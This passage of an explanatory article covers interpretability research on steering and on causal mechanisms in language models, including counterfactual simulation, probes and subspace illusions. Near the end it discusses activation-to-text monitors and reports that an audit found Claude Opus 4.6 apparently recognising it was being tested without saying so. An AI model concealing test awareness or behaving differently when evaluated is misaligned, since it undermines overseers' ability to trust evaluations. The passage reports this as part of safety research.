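The directions also kept working when the question changed. Wu and colleagues fitted them on questions with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then used them on questions with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Accuracy was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after it. For the algorithm with both checks, accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put unrelated text before the question, and by the same amount when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the biggest differences were in the last layers at the final token, where the model turns its result into a word. If the answer format changes, an edit to the checks might therefore be more likely to keep working than an edit close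 to the output.

### Predicting which answers are right

If a model answers correctly because it uses a certain mechanism, we might expect it to make more mistakes when that mechanism breaks down. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks for which other researchers had already proposed at least part of a mechanism:

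- naming the person in a sentence whose name isn't repeated
- the price-range task
- naming the country a city is in
- answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions
- following an instruction to act as if it knows nothing about Harry Potter

They made two changes to each task that left the correct method the same, such as adding typos or rephrasing the question. All ten changes made the model less accurate.

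Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the value a model has stored has the right effect in other questions. In the first task, the stored variable is whether the unrepeated name came first or second. The method has four steps:

1. Use questions that the model answers correctly to find the directions that hold the variable.
2. Run the model on a new question, and save both its answer and its activation along those directions.
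3. Insert the saved value into runs on several old questions that the model answers correctly.
4. Work out what the simple algorithm would answer in each of those runs, and count how often the model agrees.

For $k$ old questions, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{model's answer}_i = \text{algorithm's answer}_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Another version uses the probabilities of the first few tokens, so it doesn't need to extract an answer from the text.

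Suppose the new question is "Mary and John were working at the office. John decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Mary", which implies that it stored "first". Inserting the saved value into an old question about Alice and Tom should then make the model answer "Alice", even if the right answer there was "Tom". If the model gives the first-listed name in nine of ten old questions, the score is 0.9. If the model had answered "John" to the new question but inserting the saved value still produced the first-listed name in nine of ten old questions, the score would be 0.1, a sign that something went wrong between the stored value and the answer.

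Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to come from either the new question or the model's answer to it. Using the model's answer is more useful in practice, since anyone who can work out the right value from the question can usually work out the right answer too. But with this option, a model that stores the wrong value and uses it consistently will score high even though its answer is wrong.

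Value probing is an alternative that avoids the extra runs. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same directions, again using questions that the model gets right. The score for a new question is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the answer is probably right, while 0.55 suggests that the model doesn't clearly represent either value. However, a linear classifier can also give a value a very high probability when the activation is unlike any it was trained on.

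Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For each task, the table shows one change and the best result from any version of each method.

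| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City's country, different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, extra misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
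| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best for eight of the ten changes, and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

The probe in the price-range task is an example of a reduced-form relationship that failed. On the original questions it scored 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency sign changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86. The same kind of probe trained on the causal variables scored only 0.69 after the change, so reading the right part of the activation wasn't enough to keep the probe accurate.

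Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as conditions got harder. In one version of the city task, the prompt contained two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

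### Where the predictions were weaker

On the original MMLU questions, the model's confidence predicted its behaviour slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.81 compared with 0.79). Counterfactual simulation did better when the questions had a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A", but only by 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU's subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format. The known mechanism covers how the model selects an option, so it may not help much with prediction when the model doesn't know enough law or algebra.

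Some parts of the activations in earlier layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these parts easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always read a price correctly but sometimes compare it with the limits incorrectly. Swapping the price would change the answer, but we couldn't tell whether the comparison worked by checking that the model had read the price correctly. A mechanism is therefore most useful for prediction if we check the step that is likely to fail.

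The scores also don't show how many warnings would be false alarms in practice, because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a method caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers, 89% of its warnings would be correct in a balanced test. If only 4% of the model's answers were wrong, as in the Harry Potter task with longer passages, 25% of its warnings would be correct.

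### From correct answers to successful steering

Huang and colleagues predict whether a model answers correctly, not whether an edit changes its behaviour as intended. Either can easily happen without the other. A model might check prices perfectly in a new currency even though a steering vector fitted on dollars no longer affects the check. Steering might also succeed after the mechanism has failed, by making the desired words more likely.

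The Harry Potter task most resembles steering, because success means an instruction has taken effect. It was also one of the weaker cases for counterfactual simulation, which did worse than confidence on longer passages and only slightly better on a rephrased question (0.77 versus 0.74).

The price-range task would be a good direct test of steering. Researchers could fit an edit on dollar prices that makes the model treat every price as above the lower limit. The edit could be a difference-in-means vector, or a PSR edit trained on a prompt with that instruction. With limits of 2 and 6, a successful edit would change the answer for a price of 1 from no to yes, but leave the answer for a price of 7 at no. An edit that only made "yes" more likely would tend to change the answer for 7 to yes as well.

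The researchers would then collect questions with other currencies or typos, in other languages, and in long conversations. They would score each question with counterfactual simulation to predict where the edit would work, then apply the edit at its original strength. If it succeeded on 85% of questions with high scores and 40% of those with low scores, knowing the mechanism would clearly help predict success. The scores would also have to predict better than measures that take less compute, such as the model's confidence or how far its activation is from the fitting data. Checking the same questions against the four conditions for trusting an edit would help explain the failures.

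A second version could test whether the edit sets the variable. The researchers would apply the edit, save the edited value of the lower-limit check, and insert it into ordinary questions. If the model treated those prices as above the lower limit, the edit would be working through the check. This result should be a better sign that the edit will work in new conditions than a correct answer alone, because the value would have worked in several questions with different prices and limits.

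The closest existing evidence comes from Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They studied features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. Two features seemed to represent green, but only one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other was connected to later features for writing colour codes, which suggested that it would matter for a question about those codes. When they suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model answered 0000FF, the code for blue, instead of 00FF00.

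They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to affect a particular answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most strongly activated each feature. Also showing it the words each feature promotes and the feature's later connections improved the score to 0.355. Knowing what a feature connects to helps predict steering, but so far only modestly. Apart from a few individual examples, the experiment didn't test whether the predictions hold when conditions change.

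### Edits that create their own pathway

All these predictions depend on having found the right mechanism, and a successful swap doesn't guarantee that. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three internal numbers:

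$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal passes through the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

On an input of 1, the network has $h = (1, 0, 1)$. Swapping in the value from an input of 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ adds 2 to each of the first two numbers and gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced the third number. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the swap carries part of that difference into the second number, which was 0.

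Such an edit can fail in a new setting where a better-placed edit would still work. Suppose something else in the network now holds the first number at zero. The network still copies its input correctly, and swapping the third number still works. But the two inputs no longer differ along $(1, 1, 0)$, so swapping along that direction does nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the person whose name isn't repeated. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes the preference and anything higher reverses it. Replacing the entire activation inside one layer's MLP, a block that processes each token separately, gave −8%, so the block hardly seemed to matter. But swapping a single direction in that block gave 47%. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself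 cut the effect to 13.5%.

A direction in the residual stream at the same layer passed this check. Its effect was 141%, and fell only to 128% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring because Huang and colleagues took all their features from there. Anyone using a learned direction to predict steering can run the same checks. If a small part of an activation seems to have a much larger effect than the whole, or its effect depends on a part that can't influence the output, it probably isn't the mechanism the model normally uses.

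### Several explanations for one network

Even in the toy network, which direction counts as real and which as an illusion depends partly on how we describe the activations. If we describe them using $(1, 1, 0)$ and two directions at right angles to it, the contribution along $(1, 1, 0)$ is exactly $x$ and the rest cancels out, so we could treat $(1, 1, 0)$ as the direction that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in their real examples such a description would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

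Finding a mechanism therefore doesn't show that it is the only correct one. Wu and colleagues agree that even a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one. As with equivalent steering vectors, the choice between explanations matters only if they predict different behaviour in a new setting, and testing that setting can help decide between them. For example, holding the first number at zero would distinguish the two descriptions of the toy network.

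A flexible enough search can also make almost any algorithm seem to fit a model. Suppose a model always gets the price-range task right, and its activation contains enough information to recover the question. We could then make it look as if the model uses the midpoint of the range, even if it doesn't. For example, if the limits are 3 and 8 and the price is 7, the midpoint is 5.5 and the answer is yes. To "change the midpoint" to 3, we could recover the question from the activation, work out that the limits should now be 0.5 and 5.5, and insert the activation for the new question. The model would say no, as the midpoint algorithm predicts. The same method would work for every swap, but only because our search procedure works out the new limits.

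Restricting the search to linear directions prevents this, although it can miss variables that the model stores in a more complicated way. A linear search can still find patterns that arise by chance. When Wu and colleagues ran theirs on a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, the accuracy reached 69%, compared with 66% from always giving the most common answer. They could also find directions that made the random network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no".

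Tests with changed questions exposed the problem. Accuracy for the random network fell to zero in all of them, while accuracy for Alpaca barely fell. So tests in new conditions are useful for checking a proposed mechanism as well as for predicting behaviour.

### Different mechanisms for different inputs

A model may also use more than one method for the same task. In the price-range task, Huang and colleagues noticed that Llama might output "no" without checking the upper limit if the price is below the lower limit. The part of the activation that usually holds the upper-limit check might then contain nothing meaningful, and copying it into another question would give a misleading result.

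Average accuracy can hide cases where a model doesn't use the known mechanism. A score of 0.9 could mean that the model uses another method on a tenth of the questions, and such questions may be more common in a new setting. Counterfactual simulation partly deals with this because it scores each new question separately. However, it can only show that the known mechanism seems to be missing, not what the model is doing instead or whether steering would still work.

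A model may still be using the same method when it makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong and repeated the swaps for the algorithm with both checks. Accuracy fell to 0.71, but the locations where swaps worked were largely the same as before (a correlation of 0.84). Alpaca seems to have used much the same mechanism and narrowly missed the right answer.

### Interpretability tools in late 2026

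For open-ended behaviour like flattery, nobody has a mechanism as precise as the price checks. A complete account of a model would fill that gap, but the largest research teams have moved away from trying to produce one. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that complete mechanistic accounts have been difficult to produce. Anthropic's team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

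Translating activations into text has been more successful. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to serve as a primary defence. They are also becoming more important, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra as examples.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training, and the researchers used other methods to check important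 findings. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so.

This could be useful for steering, since an edit that works only when the model recognises a test may fail in real use. A written description might also show that a long conversation has given the model a new role, like those that reversed the factuality direction in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. But it probably wouldn't show that an edit's strength should now be 0.6 instead of 1. Finding the right strength still requires measuring the effect of the prompt or the edit.

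Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the mechanisms. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most individual neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could study a model's own parts directly, without first training another network to separate its concepts. They would still need to work out how thousands of neurons combine in an unfamiliar context.

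Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons in open models steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They chose the neurons by both the text that activates them and what they add to the output. They describe a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. A PSR edit has the same form as a simple neuron, since it reads the activation along $w$ and writes along $z$.

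Researchers could therefore study a PSR edit much as they study a neuron, by collecting the text that activates it most strongly. If a sycophancy edit activates on requests for an opinion in short chats but on any mention of money in long ones, the rule that sets its strength has probably stopped tracking what the user is asking for. This check doesn't require a complete account of the model, but it doesn't show how later layers will respond to the edit.
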